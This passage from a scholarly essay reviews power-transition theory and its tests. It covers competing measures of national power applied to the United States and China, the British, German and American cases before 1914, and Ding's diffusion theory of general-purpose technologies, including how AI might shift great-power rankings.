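Houweling and Siccama also count a state as overtaking an existing great power if it joins the group with a higher score. The United States joined in 1900 and China in 1950. Their table lists the United States as a party to a power transition between 1946 and 1965, and among the strongest states only China is a plausible partner. If the partner is China, the dataset counts China as overtaking the United States in 1950 and fighting it in Korea the same year, although few people would describe the Korean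 War as a war between the United States and a country that had overtaken it. Removing China's wars with the United States and Britain lowers the rate of war among the strongest overtaking pairs to 6 in 15, or 40 percent, still well above the 3 in 19 for the rest.

Houweling and Siccama call their design "rather primitive". It allows twenty years for a war to follow an overtaking, a period they had no theoretical basis for choosing. They also found that 14 of the 20 states involved in an overtaking fought at least one top-ranking power, compared with 2 of the 8 other states. Three of the six that did not fight were the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1966 and 1975, which Houweling and Siccama attribute to nuclear deterrence. Organski thought that nuclear weapons had no such effect.

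Houweling and Siccama had changed the method, the measure of power and the list of states together, so it was unclear which change had strengthened the result. In *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, de Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) repeated the analysis with gross domestic product (GDP) and with the most common composite index of national power, and varied the list of states. They found substantial support for the theory, but the strength of that support depended heavily on the measure and the states included.

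Organski treated alliances as nearly irrelevant. *Power, Alliance, and Major Wars, 1816-1975* (Kim 1989) examines the dispute between that view and balance-of-power theory. Kim's 1992 study of the years 1648 to 1815 counts allies' support as part of each side's strength, and finds that war was most likely when the challenger's side had caught up with the dominant power's. By this measure, a challenger can reach equality by gaining allies as well as by growing at home.

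Kim estimates that the probability of war rises by 34 percentage points, from 62 to 96 percent, as the weaker side goes from 15 percent of the stronger side's power to equality. The calculation omits the constant term, however, so the 62 percent figure is not a forecast of war between such unequal sides. The change in the odds of war is more useful. Over the same range, the odds multiply by about fourteen (e raised to 3.139 × 0.85), which would raise a 5 percent chance of war to about 43 percent.

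His list of great powers includes only states with at least a tenth of the world's naval strength, partly because he lacked naval data for land powers. It therefore leaves out Austria, Prussia, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire.

Lemke and Werner, in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), tried to measure dissatisfaction, a part of Organski's theory that most tests had neglected. They treated a challenger as committed to change if its extraordinary military buildup exceeded the dominant power's. They also replaced the single global hierarchy with a series of local ones, so that they could test the theory on minor powers and their regional leaders. War was significantly more likely when parity and such a buildup coincided. But a state may also arm because it expects to be attacked or has already decided on war, and in those cases the buildup is a poor measure of whether it dislikes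 the international order. In a later book on Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, Lemke found that parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war in all four regions, but raised the risk by different amounts.

DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, reviewed the existing research and judged it generally progressive, meaning that revisions to the theory had led to new predictions instead of just defending old ones. They especially praised the work on local hierarchies, but saw signs of degeneration in the work on when such wars start, who starts them and why. The bargaining model and Organski's account disagree on these points, so even a robust correlation between overtaking and war does not settle which account is right.

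*State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (Gibler 2017) reports the most damaging later result: the link between parity and militarised disputes disappears after controlling for the conditions under which states entered the international system. Neighbouring states often enter together and develop under similar conditions, so they tend to be similar in strength, and neighbours are also more likely to quarrel. Gibler also found no relationship between parity and the wars of 1816 to 2001. His argument depends on relative strength changing little over time, which is true of most pairs of states but not of the United States and China. The result is therefore stronger evidence against parity as a general cause of war than against overtaking as a cause of war among the few strongest states.

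### Four measures of power

All of these tests require a numerical measure of national power. Drezner (2019) writes that scholars of international relations are certain that power is their defining concept but disagree about what it means. When two large powers are close together at the top, the choice of measure can change which one ranks ahead. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, reports that the common measures correlate strongly and that switching between them is unlikely to change most results, but that correlation comes largely from the enormous differences between big states and small ones.

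GDP at market exchange rates converts each country's output into dollars at those rates. It shows what a country could buy abroad, such as oil or foreign chips. GDP at purchasing-power parity (a term unrelated to parity between states) corrects for price differences, so that a haircut or a soldier's day of work counts equally wherever it occurs. It is the better guide to what a government can obtain at home. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund estimated China's output for that year at $19.4 trillion at market rates and about $41 trillion at purchasing-power parity. A dollar exchanged for yuan therefore buys roughly twice as much in China as in the United States.

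The Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project, averages a country's share of the world total in six items:

index = (military personnel + military spending + iron and steel + energy use + population + urban population) / 6.

Version 6.0 of the data ends in 2016, when China scored about 0.23 and the United States about 0.13. Approximate world shares for 2024 give much the same result. The steel figures come from the World Steel Association, the military spending figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and the rest from similar sources.

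| Item | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 10% | 6% |
| Military spending | 12% | 37% |
| Iron and steel | 53% | 4% |
| Energy use | 27% | 16% |
| Population | 17% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
| Average | 23% | 12% |

Steel alone accounts for about three quarters of China's lead. The index made sense for 1914, when steel went into guns and battleships. It is much less clear that a country using half the world's steel for apartment blocks and bridges gains a corresponding advantage in war. Without steel, China still leads by 17 percent to 14, because three of the remaining five items are counts of people.

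Michael Beckley objected to such totals in *The Power of Nations* (2018). A large population produces a lot, but it also has to be fed, policed and cared for, and a poor country has little left over. Nineteenth-century China had a huge economy but lost wars to much smaller Britain. Beckley found that his net measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, predicted the winners of wars and disputes better than GDP or the composite index.

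For a given GDP, a larger population lowers a country's net score. If China's GDP is r times that of the United States and its population is n times as large, its net score is r × (r/n), or r²/n, times the American score. With n at about 4.1, China would need an economy about twice the size of America's to match the American score.

### The United States and China under each measure

These measures give four different codings of the same pair.

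| Measure | China relative to the United States | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Composite index, 2024 (approximate) | 190% | Overtook in the 1990s |
| GDP at purchasing-power parity, 2025 | 134% | Overtook in the mid-2010s |
| GDP at market rates, 2025 | 63% | Below parity, and falling back since 2021 |
| Net measure, 2025 | 10% at market rates, 44% at purchasing-power parity | Far below parity |

Even the overtaking in the second row has no firm date. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund estimated that China was passing the United States that year. A later international comparison of prices put the two almost level in 2017, at $19.6 trillion for China and $19.5 trillion for the United States. The revised price data alone moved the estimated date of the overtaking by about three years.

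If a researcher added the United States and China to Houweling and Siccama's table, their classification would depend on the measure of power. By the composite index, China has overtaken the United States, and no war followed within twenty years. By GDP at purchasing-power parity, China has also overtaken the United States, but less than twenty years ago. By GDP at market exchange rates, the two countries are still unequal, a category in which war was about half as common. Advocates of the theory can therefore cite one standard dataset to argue that the danger lies ahead, and critics can cite another to argue that it has passed.

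The bargaining model gives some reason to prefer Beckley's measure, if his results on past winners hold up, because the model depends on the chance of winning a war. But in a war over Taiwan, distance and the forces within reach could count for more than any national total. Organski and Kugler had found that national resources did not predict the winners of wars well unless one also considered how effectively the government could mobilise them.

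### Whether China has peaked

At market exchange rates, China's GDP rose to about three quarters of America's in 2021 and then fell to 63 percent. Much of the reversal came from a strong dollar, American inflation and falling prices in China. According to official figures, China's real output kept growing faster than America's, so its lead at purchasing-power parity widened over the same years. Disagreement about whether China has peaked is partly about which measure to use.

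Gartzke argues that China's slide into deflation means the danger of the kind of war Thucydides described may have just passed, because a leading power that has stopped declining has no reason to attack. Hal Brands and Beckley drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Danger Zone* (2022), arguing that a rising power whose growth is stalling may turn aggressive before its opportunities close. In the bargaining model, both arguments can be right, because a Chinese peak would remove the American motive for preventive war and could give China one.

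In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) write that America's relative decline seems inevitable, but they expect it to pass without a major war with China, mainly because of nuclear deterrence and military technologies that favour the defender.

Doran's work offers some statistical support for worrying about peaks. He tracked a single state's share of power over time and argued that the risk of war is high at its turning points, including its peak. As Houweling and Siccama summarise his results for the strongest states, eleven of twenty cases with a turning point led to war, and none of the sixteen without one did. But researchers can date a peak only some time afterwards. Houweling and Siccama (1991), in *Power Transitions and Critical Points as Predictors of Great Power War*, found that Doran had changed the dates of several turning points between publications,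 in ways that strengthened his result. Dating China's peak to 2021 involves similar discretion, with less data.

### How AI would enter the measures

None of the four measures has a term for AI. Each would register it indirectly, and mostly late.

GDP at market rates reflects AI spending quickly, because a new data centre counts as investment in the year a company builds it. But the chips inside are often imported, and the national accounts subtract imports. A larger effect would require firms to produce more with AI, which depends on adoption. Suppose that China's GDP, measured in dollars, grows two percentage points a year faster than America's. It would rise from 63 percent of America's GDP to the 80 percent threshold for parity in about twelve years. If AI added one point a year to American growth alone, this would take about 24 years. That would be an enormous economic effect, but after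 three years the ratio would be only about two percentage points lower than it would have been without it.

Purchasing-power parity adds another delay because it relies on price surveys conducted several years apart. Falling prices for AI services are also hard to compare between countries.

AI can count towards the composite index only through the military budget and the electricity that data centres consume. Some effects would be perverse. A country that replaced soldiers with autonomous weapons would lose points for personnel, and a model that wasted electricity would add more to the score than an efficient one. The version 6.0 data also end before today's large language models appeared.

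Beckley's measure responds most strongly to output growth, though only after the growth has occurred. With population unchanged, a 10 percent rise in output raises GDP and GDP per head by 10 percent each, so the score, which multiplies the two, rises by 21 percent.

The revenue of an American AI company counts towards American GDP whether or not the government can direct what the company does. He and his colleagues also expect AI to shift some power from states to companies and other private actors, and state totals would not show this shift at all. Organski and Kugler's attention to mobilisation is useful here, but their index of political capacity is based on how much governments extract from their economies. A government might tax an AI company heavily without being able to use its models in a war.

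The largest gap concerns a military capability that arrives before any economic effect. According to He and colleagues, a foolproof offensive capability held by a single great power could upset their peaceful forecast. Such a capability could transform the odds of winning a war within months without changing any of the four rankings. They think this is unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread too quickly for one state to keep them to itself.

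## Britain, Germany and the United States before 1914

By 1913, the United States and Germany had both overtaken Britain in total output. Britain gave way to the United States in a series of disputes but went to war with Germany in 1914. Comparing the two cases holds the ruling power and the period constant, which is not possible with Harvard's list. The comparison becomes harder if Britain and Germany are not the right pair of states for explaining the war.

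### When each country passed Britain

*Aggregate and Per Capita GDP in Europe, 1870-2000* (Broadberry and Klein, 2011) estimates each country's GDP within its borders at the time, correcting for differences in prices. Its estimates give the following ratios.

| Comparison | 1870 | 1890 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States relative to Britain | 95% | 141% | 225% |
| Germany relative to Britain | 79% | 90% | 122% |
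| Russia relative to Britain | 92% | 75% | 115% |
| Russia relative to Germany | 117% | 84% | 95% |

*Twilight of the Titans*, MacDonald and Parent's study of how great powers respond to decline, dates Britain's two declines to 1872 and 1908. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates show the United States overtaking Britain in output around the first date and Germany doing so around the second. A recession cut British output by 4 percent in 1908, which helps explain why Germany overtook Britain that year.

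The date when Germany's output overtook Britain's also depends on which borders are used for Germany. Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* uses modern borders, which exclude the territory Germany lost in the two world wars. It puts German output in 1913 at $237 billion in 1990 prices, about 6 percent above Britain's. Within its 1913 borders, Germany was 22 percent ahead. If both economies grew steadily between Broadberry and Klein's figures for 1890 and 1913, Germany would have overtaken Britain in about 1898.

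Projecting output back from 1990 could distort such comparisons, because relative prices have changed so much. However, Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) reports that Broadberry compared Britain with Germany and with the United States sector by sector, using weights from the 1930s, and got compatible results.

The United States passed Britain in steel production in 1886, fourteen years after passing it in total output. Germany passed Britain in steel in 1893, five to fifteen years before it did so in total output. Because a lead in an important industry can come well before or well after a lead in total output, it is a poor way to date a power transition.

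According to the Belfer Center, the American economy did not overtake that of the whole British Empire until 1916. Counting the empire means that the United States overtook Britain more than forty years later than if Britain is counted alone, and that Germany did not overtake Britain at all. On Beckley's net measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, Germany and Britain were almost exactly level in 1913.

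### Concessions to the United States

Schake's *Safe Passage* (2017) examines nine points of tension between Britain and the United States from 1823 to the Second World War. In an interview in Nelson's *Bow to the Hegemon*, she identifies 1895 as the year when war was most likely. Britain and Venezuela had long disputed the border of British Guiana, and the American government demanded that Britain accept arbitration. When Britain refused, President Grover Cleveland announced that the United States would determine the border itself and resist any British claim beyond it. Congress backed him unanimously, although by Schake's account the American navy had only six ships in the Caribbean.

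In January 1896 Britain's prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister that a war with America in the near future had become "something more than a possibility". His government then agreed to arbitration. The tribunal awarded Britain most of the disputed territory in 1899, but the government had accepted that Washington could intervene in a British dispute in South America.

Britain then made two larger concessions. An 1850 treaty barred either country from having exclusive control of a canal across Central America. Britain gave up this protection in 1901, which allowed the United States to build and run the canal alone. In 1903 a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one Briton settled the border between Alaska and Canada largely on American terms, because the British member sided with the Americans.

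The Admiralty's policy was to keep as many battleships as the next two navies combined, but it had already quietly stopped counting the American navy. The Belfer Center quotes the navy minister, Lord Selborne, acknowledging in 1901 that the Americans could afford a larger fleet than Britain's and saying he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. Three years later the navy's professional head called planning for war with the United States a waste of time, since Britain would certainly lose.

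Salisbury in effect regretted that Britain had not fought a preventive war against the United States. He wished it had intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced the United States to "manageable proportions".

### The naval race with Germany

Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 set targets of 19 and then 38 battleships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, thought Britain would avoid war with Germany if the German fleet could badly damage the British one, even in defeat. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster and had more heavy guns than any earlier battleship. As Sandhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, the new design made older battleships obsolete and so eliminated Britain's existing advantage.

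Germany commissioned its first dreadnought in October 1909, almost three years after Britain, which by then had seven dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers. Britain ordered eight more that year because it feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme. By August 1914, Britain had 29 such ships in service and Germany had 17. Britain's short technical lead had been enough to rebuild its advantage in numbers, but Germany had not given up the race.

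The budgets also suggest that the naval race had passed its peak. By A. J. P. Taylor's figures, British naval spending rose from £29 million in 1900 to £40 million in 1910 and £47 million in 1914. German naval spending rose from £7 million in 1900 to £21 million in 1910, but only to £22 million in 1914. Between 1910 and 1914, Germany put nearly all of its additional military spending into the army, whose budget more than doubled from £41 million to £88 million.

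### Three codings of 1914

Harvard's file treats Germany as the rising power and Britain, supported by France and Russia, as the ruling one. If that is right, the danger should have increased as Germany gained on Britain, and British fear should have been a major cause of the war. Many in Britain did fear Germany, and Selborne wrote in 1902 that Germany was building its navy with a war against Britain in mind. But the naval race had eased by 1914, and Britain entered the war only after Germany had declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium. Commercial rivalry also did less harm than many in Britain believed. The economic historian Crafts finds that growing German industry and exports only slightly reduced British national income.

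In Organski and Kugler's theory, Germany was a dissatisfied challenger, which should attack the dominant nation at around parity. Germany passed 80 percent of Britain's output in the early 1870s, so the two had been at parity for about four decades before they fought. The war came closer to the point when Germany's output overtook Britain's, six or sixteen years earlier depending on the borders used. But the theory predicts that the challenger will attack while it is still weaker. Counting Britain's empire could restore the fit, as could adding France and Russia to Britain's side, though Organski gave alliances little weight. Germany's leaders also spent the last days of the 1914 crisis trying to keep Britain out of the war, which would be odd if Germany was attacking Britain to replace it as the dominant nation.

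Copeland codes Russia as the rising power and Germany as the declining one. His theory therefore predicts that Germany would avoid war until its forces were ready and then fight before Russia became too strong. German planners expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs three to one by 1917. French money was also paying for railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks. Germany's war plan assumed Russia would take six weeks, the time Germany needed to defeat France first.

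A forecast based on national output would have been much less alarming. Russia's economy grew about half a percentage point a year faster than Germany's between 1890 and 1913, and at those rates it would have caught up in about 1924. On Beckley's measure, Russia had only 35 percent of Germany's power in 1913. If Copeland is right, a researcher who relied on these measures would miss the shift that German leaders feared most.

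A state can be rising relative to one rival and declining relative to another. Before 1914, Germany was gaining on Britain while Russia was gaining on Germany, so whether the "rising power" started the war depends on which pair is compared. Researchers who study the United States and China also have to choose a pair, and their results may change if, for example, they compare China with the American alliance system instead of the United States alone.

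### Did Germany want a general war?

In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate whether Germany started a preventive war. Copeland frames the disagreement as one over how German leaders ranked the possible outcomes. The second column below shows his version of Trachtenberg's view.

| Preference | Germany in Copeland's account | Germany in Trachtenberg's account |
|---|---|---|
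| First | Continental war with Austria's support | Local war in the Balkans |
| Second | Local war in the Balkans | Negotiated peace |
| Third | Negotiated peace | Existing peace |
| Fourth | Existing peace | Continental war with Austria's support |
| Fifth | Continental war without Austria | Continental war without Austria |

In the first column, no compromise would have satisfied Germany, because only a continental war could stop Russia's rise. In the second, Germany took a risk, hoping its opponents would back down, and the crisis escalated out of control.

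Copeland's best evidence is the contrast between two Balkan crises. In the winter of 1912–13, Austria and Russia both mobilised forces on their common border, and Germany held Austria back. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned the Austrians that using force would be a grave error while they might still settle the conflict later on better terms. Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, wrote that a European war was bound to come but that the Slavs had to be seen as the aggressors. In July 1914, with its military preparations further advanced, Germany urged Austria to act against Serbia. Copeland also asks why Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, when talks were still possible and it did not expect to start fighting Russia for weeks.

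From December 1912 onwards, a burst of newspaper articles warned the German public that Russia would attack in 1917 unless Germany struck first, according to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare that cite the historians Fritz Fischer and Imanuel Geiss.

This evidence makes it hard to leave Russia out of the explanation, but it does not establish Copeland's full ranking. The murder of the Austrian heir in June 1914 gave Austria a stronger grievance than it had in 1913, so Germany might have changed its advice without deciding on a general war. Trachtenberg agrees that Germany had preventive motives, but finds similar thinking in France and Russia. He also thinks historians have underestimated how much Germany was reacting to Russia's mobilisation. Copeland replies that France and Russia preferred the existing peace, and were willing to fight in 1914 only because they thought Germany had made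 war unavoidable.

Stephen Schuker, another contributor to Jervis and colleagues, also holds Germany mainly responsible, but he objects to calling the war preventive. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army, so in his view they were acting on a hypothetical threat. This is a good objection to the claim that Germany had to fight in self-defence, but it matters less to the bargaining model, which doesn't require the declining state to expect an attack. Jervis thinks German fears about a rearmed Russia were not unreasonable.

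Historians remain divided. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, sees support eroding for the view that Germany was fully responsible. Of the three codings, Copeland's seems to explain the war's timing best, though he built his theory knowing when the war began.

### Why Britain gave way to one and fought the other

Britain fought Germany but not the United States, and the amount by which each economy overtook Britain's does not explain why. The American economy went from slightly smaller than Britain's to more than twice as large, while Germany's ended up 22 percent larger. A large shift in economic size was therefore not enough to cause war.

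Distance is a more promising explanation. Germany kept its battle fleet across the North Sea from England, and if it had defeated France, it could have controlled the coast facing Britain. The United States was across the Atlantic, and its demands concerned the Western Hemisphere. Distance also made it harder for Britain to resist those demands, because Canada was far from Britain and easy for the United States to invade. But distance alone did not prevent war, since the two countries had fought in 1812.

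What each rising state wanted also mattered. When Britain and Germany discussed limiting their navies in 1912, Germany asked Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war. Keeping that promise might have left Britain alone against a power that dominated Europe. Britain took no such risk when it let the United States control a Central American canal alone, and a concession is much easier to make if it doesn't help the other side demand more next time.

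Schake puts more weight on regime and culture. Britain was becoming more democratic, while the United States was becoming an empire after its conquest of the West. She argues that the two countries came to see themselves as similar to each other and different from all others. During the Venezuelan crisis, 354 members of the British Parliament wrote to Congress in support of arbitration. She admits that her explanation is impressionistic and that she has only one peaceful transition to study.

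Her explanation also fits other countries poorly. In 1899 the British minister Joseph Chamberlain publicly proposed an alliance with both Germany and the United States, partly on grounds of racial kinship, so British politicians could find similarity in Germany when it suited them. In 1907 Britain settled its main colonial disputes with Russia, an autocracy that few Britons thought resembled their own country. Russia was overtaking Britain in total output at about that time. This may not count as a power transition, because Russia's output per head was less than a third of Britain's, but it suggests that Britain could accommodate a growing state without seeing it as similar.

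Other threats explain the settlement with Russia better, and they also help explain the American case. Britain could not prepare to fight every possible enemy at once. War on the Rocks reports that Britain had nearly nine-tenths of its battleship strength in home waters by 1907, a concentration that depended on diplomatic arrangements with the United States and Japan. However, Britain gave way over Venezuela before Germany passed its first navy law, so the German fleet cannot explain that concession. France and Russia were the more obvious naval rivals at the time.

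MacDonald and Parent emphasise deliberate retrenchment, in which a declining state cuts its commitments to match its means. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a policy brief on their research, covers eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power lost a place in the GDP ranking for at least five years. The declining state retrenched in eleven to fifteen of them, and war broke out near the transition in one to four (6 to 22 percent). This rate is far below the 75 percent in Harvard's file, whose cases came from a search for rivalries.

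Retrenchment describes British policy in the Americas well but explains it less well. Britain made its concessions 24 to 31 years after the United States overtook it in 1872, whereas MacDonald and Parent find that the speed of decline best predicts how much a state retrenches. After Germany overtook it in 1908, Britain spent more on its navy and was at war within six years. Some naval historians also dispute that Britain was in strategic decline, an idea they trace largely to Arthur Marder's work and consider poorly supported by the archives. And since declining states choose when to retrench, they may do so mostly when the risks are low, which would make the policy look safer than it is.

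### What the comparison can establish

The American case shows that overtaking does not always lead to war, even when the shift is large and the two states have serious disputes. It cannot show which explanation for the peace is right, because the United States differed from Germany in distance, regime and demands, and two outcomes are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Britain's settlement with Russia makes cultural similarity look slightly less necessary for peace.

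The two outcomes are also linked. Britain's concessions to the United States freed ships for use against Germany, and the German threat gave Britain more reason to keep Washington friendly.

If Copeland is right, Britain and Germany are better compared as declining powers, each losing ground to a larger country, the United States in Britain's case and Russia in Germany's. Britain made concessions, while Germany attacked. Britain faced a gradual change with no obvious deadline, in a hemisphere it could safely leave. Germany shared a border with its rival, and German generals expected their war plan to stop working within about three years. This difference fits the bargaining model's prediction that rapid shifts in power make war more likely, but Germany's leaders may also have been more willing to gamble.

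## General-purpose technologies and three industrial revolutions

Britain, Germany and the United States changed rank as powers before 1914, while electricity, machine tools and industrial chemistry spread through all three economies. Technology may have helped decide which country came out ahead, and AI might do the same for the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because AI has many more uses than a weapon such as a missile or a submarine. If he is right, earlier industrial revolutions are the obvious place to look for evidence about AI and war.

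### Three criteria and a long delay

Economists largely agree on three criteria for a general-purpose technology, which go back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The technology must have great scope for continual improvement. It must be pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it for many purposes. It must also have strong complementarities with other technologies, so its full benefits arrive only after people adapt machines, buildings and working methods to it. In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe give the example of aircraft propulsion, which kept improving and complemented other inventions but has too narrow a range of uses to qualify.

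Electricity meets all three criteria, and it took decades to pay off. Ding and Dafoe date the dynamo, an early generator, to 1866. The electric lamp followed in 1879 and the first power stations in 1881. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Electricity overtook steam in factories by 1920. Devine (1983) puts its share at about 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

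A steam-powered factory typically ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with one large electric motor changed little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines to suit the work, but that required new machine tools and often a new building. Productivity in American manufacturing began to grow much faster only after the First World War.

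Computers later presented a similar puzzle. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David thought that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos. The American productivity boom came in the 1990s.

### Where a technological advantage comes from

A common theory in international relations traces economic leadership to leading sectors, the fast-growing new industries that form around a major invention. In an interview with The Wire China, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding likens a country in this theory to a firm with a new phone. The firm earns monopoly profits on its exports until competitors make their own version, and it reinvests those profits in further growth.

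Ding proposed an alternative in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), and developed it in a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the greatest advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, even if another country invented it. The two theories disagree on three main points.

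| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the advantage | A near-monopoly on innovation in a few new industries | Adoption across most of the economy |
| When it pays | Soon after the breakthrough, until rivals copy it | Decades later |
| Institutions that matter most | Research spending, elite scientists, close networks in key industries | Training that produces large numbers of ordinary engineers |

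Ding emphasises training because someone has to adapt a general-purpose technology to each of its uses. A cotton mill and a shipyard need different machines, and both need mechanics who can install and repair them. He calls the institutions that train such people "skill infrastructure". They included mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures during the first industrial revolution, and university computer science programmes in the computer age.

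The power transitions in Ding's theory are changes in economic leadership. The theory does not address whether they end in war, so it covers less than its title might suggest. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he does not claim to explain everything about Britain's rise. He asks how technology, if it drove that rise, made Britain the leader in productivity and economic efficiency.

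### Britain and the United States

Ding's first case is Britain between about 1780 and 1840. Cotton is the obvious leading sector, since production surged after the invention of two spinning machines, the spinning jenny and the water frame. But Wellisz (2024) reports in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, that textiles account for only a small part of the later growth in British productivity, industrial output and output per head.

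The timing also supports the diffusion explanation. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), another review, from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that Britain's industrial output and total factor productivity (the part of output not explained by the quantities of labour and capital) began to rise steeply only decades after those inventions. Ding attributes this growth to the spread of mechanisation and the factory system through many industries, which depended on cheap iron and a wide pool of mechanics. He argues that this spread allowed Britain to overtake France and the Netherlands.

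The second case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. Britain and Germany were more advanced in science, and Germany led the new chemical industry, but American manufacturers were better at making interchangeable parts. Advances in machine tools let them cut metal and wood so precisely that the owner of a broken rifle could replace one part instead of the whole gun. Makers of sewing machines and bicycles adopted the same methods.

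*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Two reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, point out that leading-sector theorists treat Germany's rise through chemicals as a model case. Ding answers that the United States gained more from chemistry than Germany did, because it used basic chemical processes in many more industries.

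Electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, came too late to explain why the United States passed Britain in total output. That happened in about 1872, a decade before there were any power stations. Machine tools fit the dates better, which may be why Ding relies on them.

### Japan's challenge

Japan's challenge to the United States is the best test of the two theories, because leading-sector theory wrongly predicts that Japan would overtake the United States. In the 1980s, Wellisz recalls, American policymakers feared that Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japanese firms did win commanding shares of these markets, but Japan's economy stagnated in the 1990s while productivity surged in the United States.

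Ding's explanation is that Japan made electronics for the world but used computers less widely than the United States did. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan in 2000–05. Ding attributes this gap to a shortage of software engineers in Japan. He also thinks Americans misjudged Japan because they could see its exports, while the spread of computers to small firms is rarely reported.

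It is hard to say how close Japan came. Ding writes that in the first half of the 1990s Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total GDP reached 71 percent. These figures can't both use the same prices, because Japan had only about half as many people, so 85 percent per head would make its total GDP about 42 percent of America's. Presumably the figure per head corrects for Japan's high prices, and the total uses market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong.

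Whether Japan is coded as having reached parity with the United States depends on the price correction. On Beckley's net measure, Japan reached about 36 percent of the American score with the correction and 101 percent without it.

David Kang, another reviewer, doubts that slow diffusion was the main reason Japan fell short. He thinks Japan's population was always too small, and that its governments' failure to reform the economy did more damage. Japanese output grew by just under 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. At 3 percent a year, it would have reached about $11 trillion by 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion.

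Ding replies, citing Beckley, that population is a poor guide to power. This answers Kang's first point better than his second. According to Ding's thesis, the gap in computer use widened during the 1990s, the same decade in which Japan stopped catching up in productivity. Stagnating firms have less money for computers, so slow adoption could have been partly a result of Japan's troubles. The case still counts against leading-sector theory, because Japan had the leading sectors and did not overtake any other country with them.

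Ding also ran a statistical test on a broader set of countries and reports that those with stronger training in software engineering adopted computers more widely. This supports the link between skills and adoption. It is much weaker evidence for the link between adoption and a change in the ranking of great powers, for which the evidence is still the three cases.

### From productivity to military power

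A lead in productivity matters for war only if it changes the odds of winning one. Ding and Dafoe extend the theory to armed forces by treating military effectiveness as analogous to productivity. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects an army or navy through many applications, and only after a long delay. Some of the effect is indirect, because more productive factories can make more arms.

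"Engines of Power", by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, uses electricity as its main example of how a general-purpose technology changes militaries. Electricity changed communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons, and took decades to spread through the branches of the armed forces.

Other scholars, including Horowitz, had expected general-purpose technologies to narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. They reasoned that weaker militaries should be able to acquire these technologies quickly, because private firms develop them and the fixed costs are fairly low. Ding and Dafoe think the gap can persist or widen, because a military needs a strong civilian industry to draw on.

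In 1904 the Russian military became the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak to support the use of electricity across its forces. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Yet Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, a much narrower technology, which suggests that general backwardness was not the only reason it failed to make wide military use of electricity.

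If Copeland is right about 1914, the state that others fear need not be the leader in technology. In his account, Germany went to war because of Russia's growing army and railways, even though Russia lagged in the most important new technology of the time.

The delay also weakens the motive for preventive war. Suppose each period in the bargaining model lasts a year and the discount factor is still 0.9. If the rising state's chance of victory rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.7 over thirty years, it gains one percentage point a year, and the left side of the inequality is always negative. Starting from 0.4, even if war did no damage, the declining state would prefer it only if its rival's chance of victory rose by more than 4.4 percentage points in one year.

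Ding and Dafoe add that the military effects of a general-purpose technology are very hard to foresee, which would weaken the motive further. But their argument concerns the technology as a whole, and a particular weapon that depends on it could still arrive quickly and alarm a rival.

### Six coding decisions

Ding chose his cases to study economic leadership. Using them to study war requires further decisions, and the most basic is when each case begins.

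Whether a case includes a war can depend on its start date. For electricity, a researcher could start with the dynamo in 1866, the first factory motor in 1884, or the point around 1920 when electricity drove half of industry. Only the first two dates include the First World War. For the British case, Ding gave The Wire China a start date of 1760, which includes the last years of the Seven Years' War. Starting in 1780 would exclude that war. If the case starts only once productivity had clearly risen, perhaps in the 1820s, Britain and France were at peace throughout.

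The unit of analysis is just as unsettled. In the 1980s Japan led the United States in consumer electronics, lagged in the use of computers, and was still catching up in output per head. Researchers could therefore code Japan in that decade as ahead, behind or rising, depending on whether they compare sectors, technologies or whole economies.

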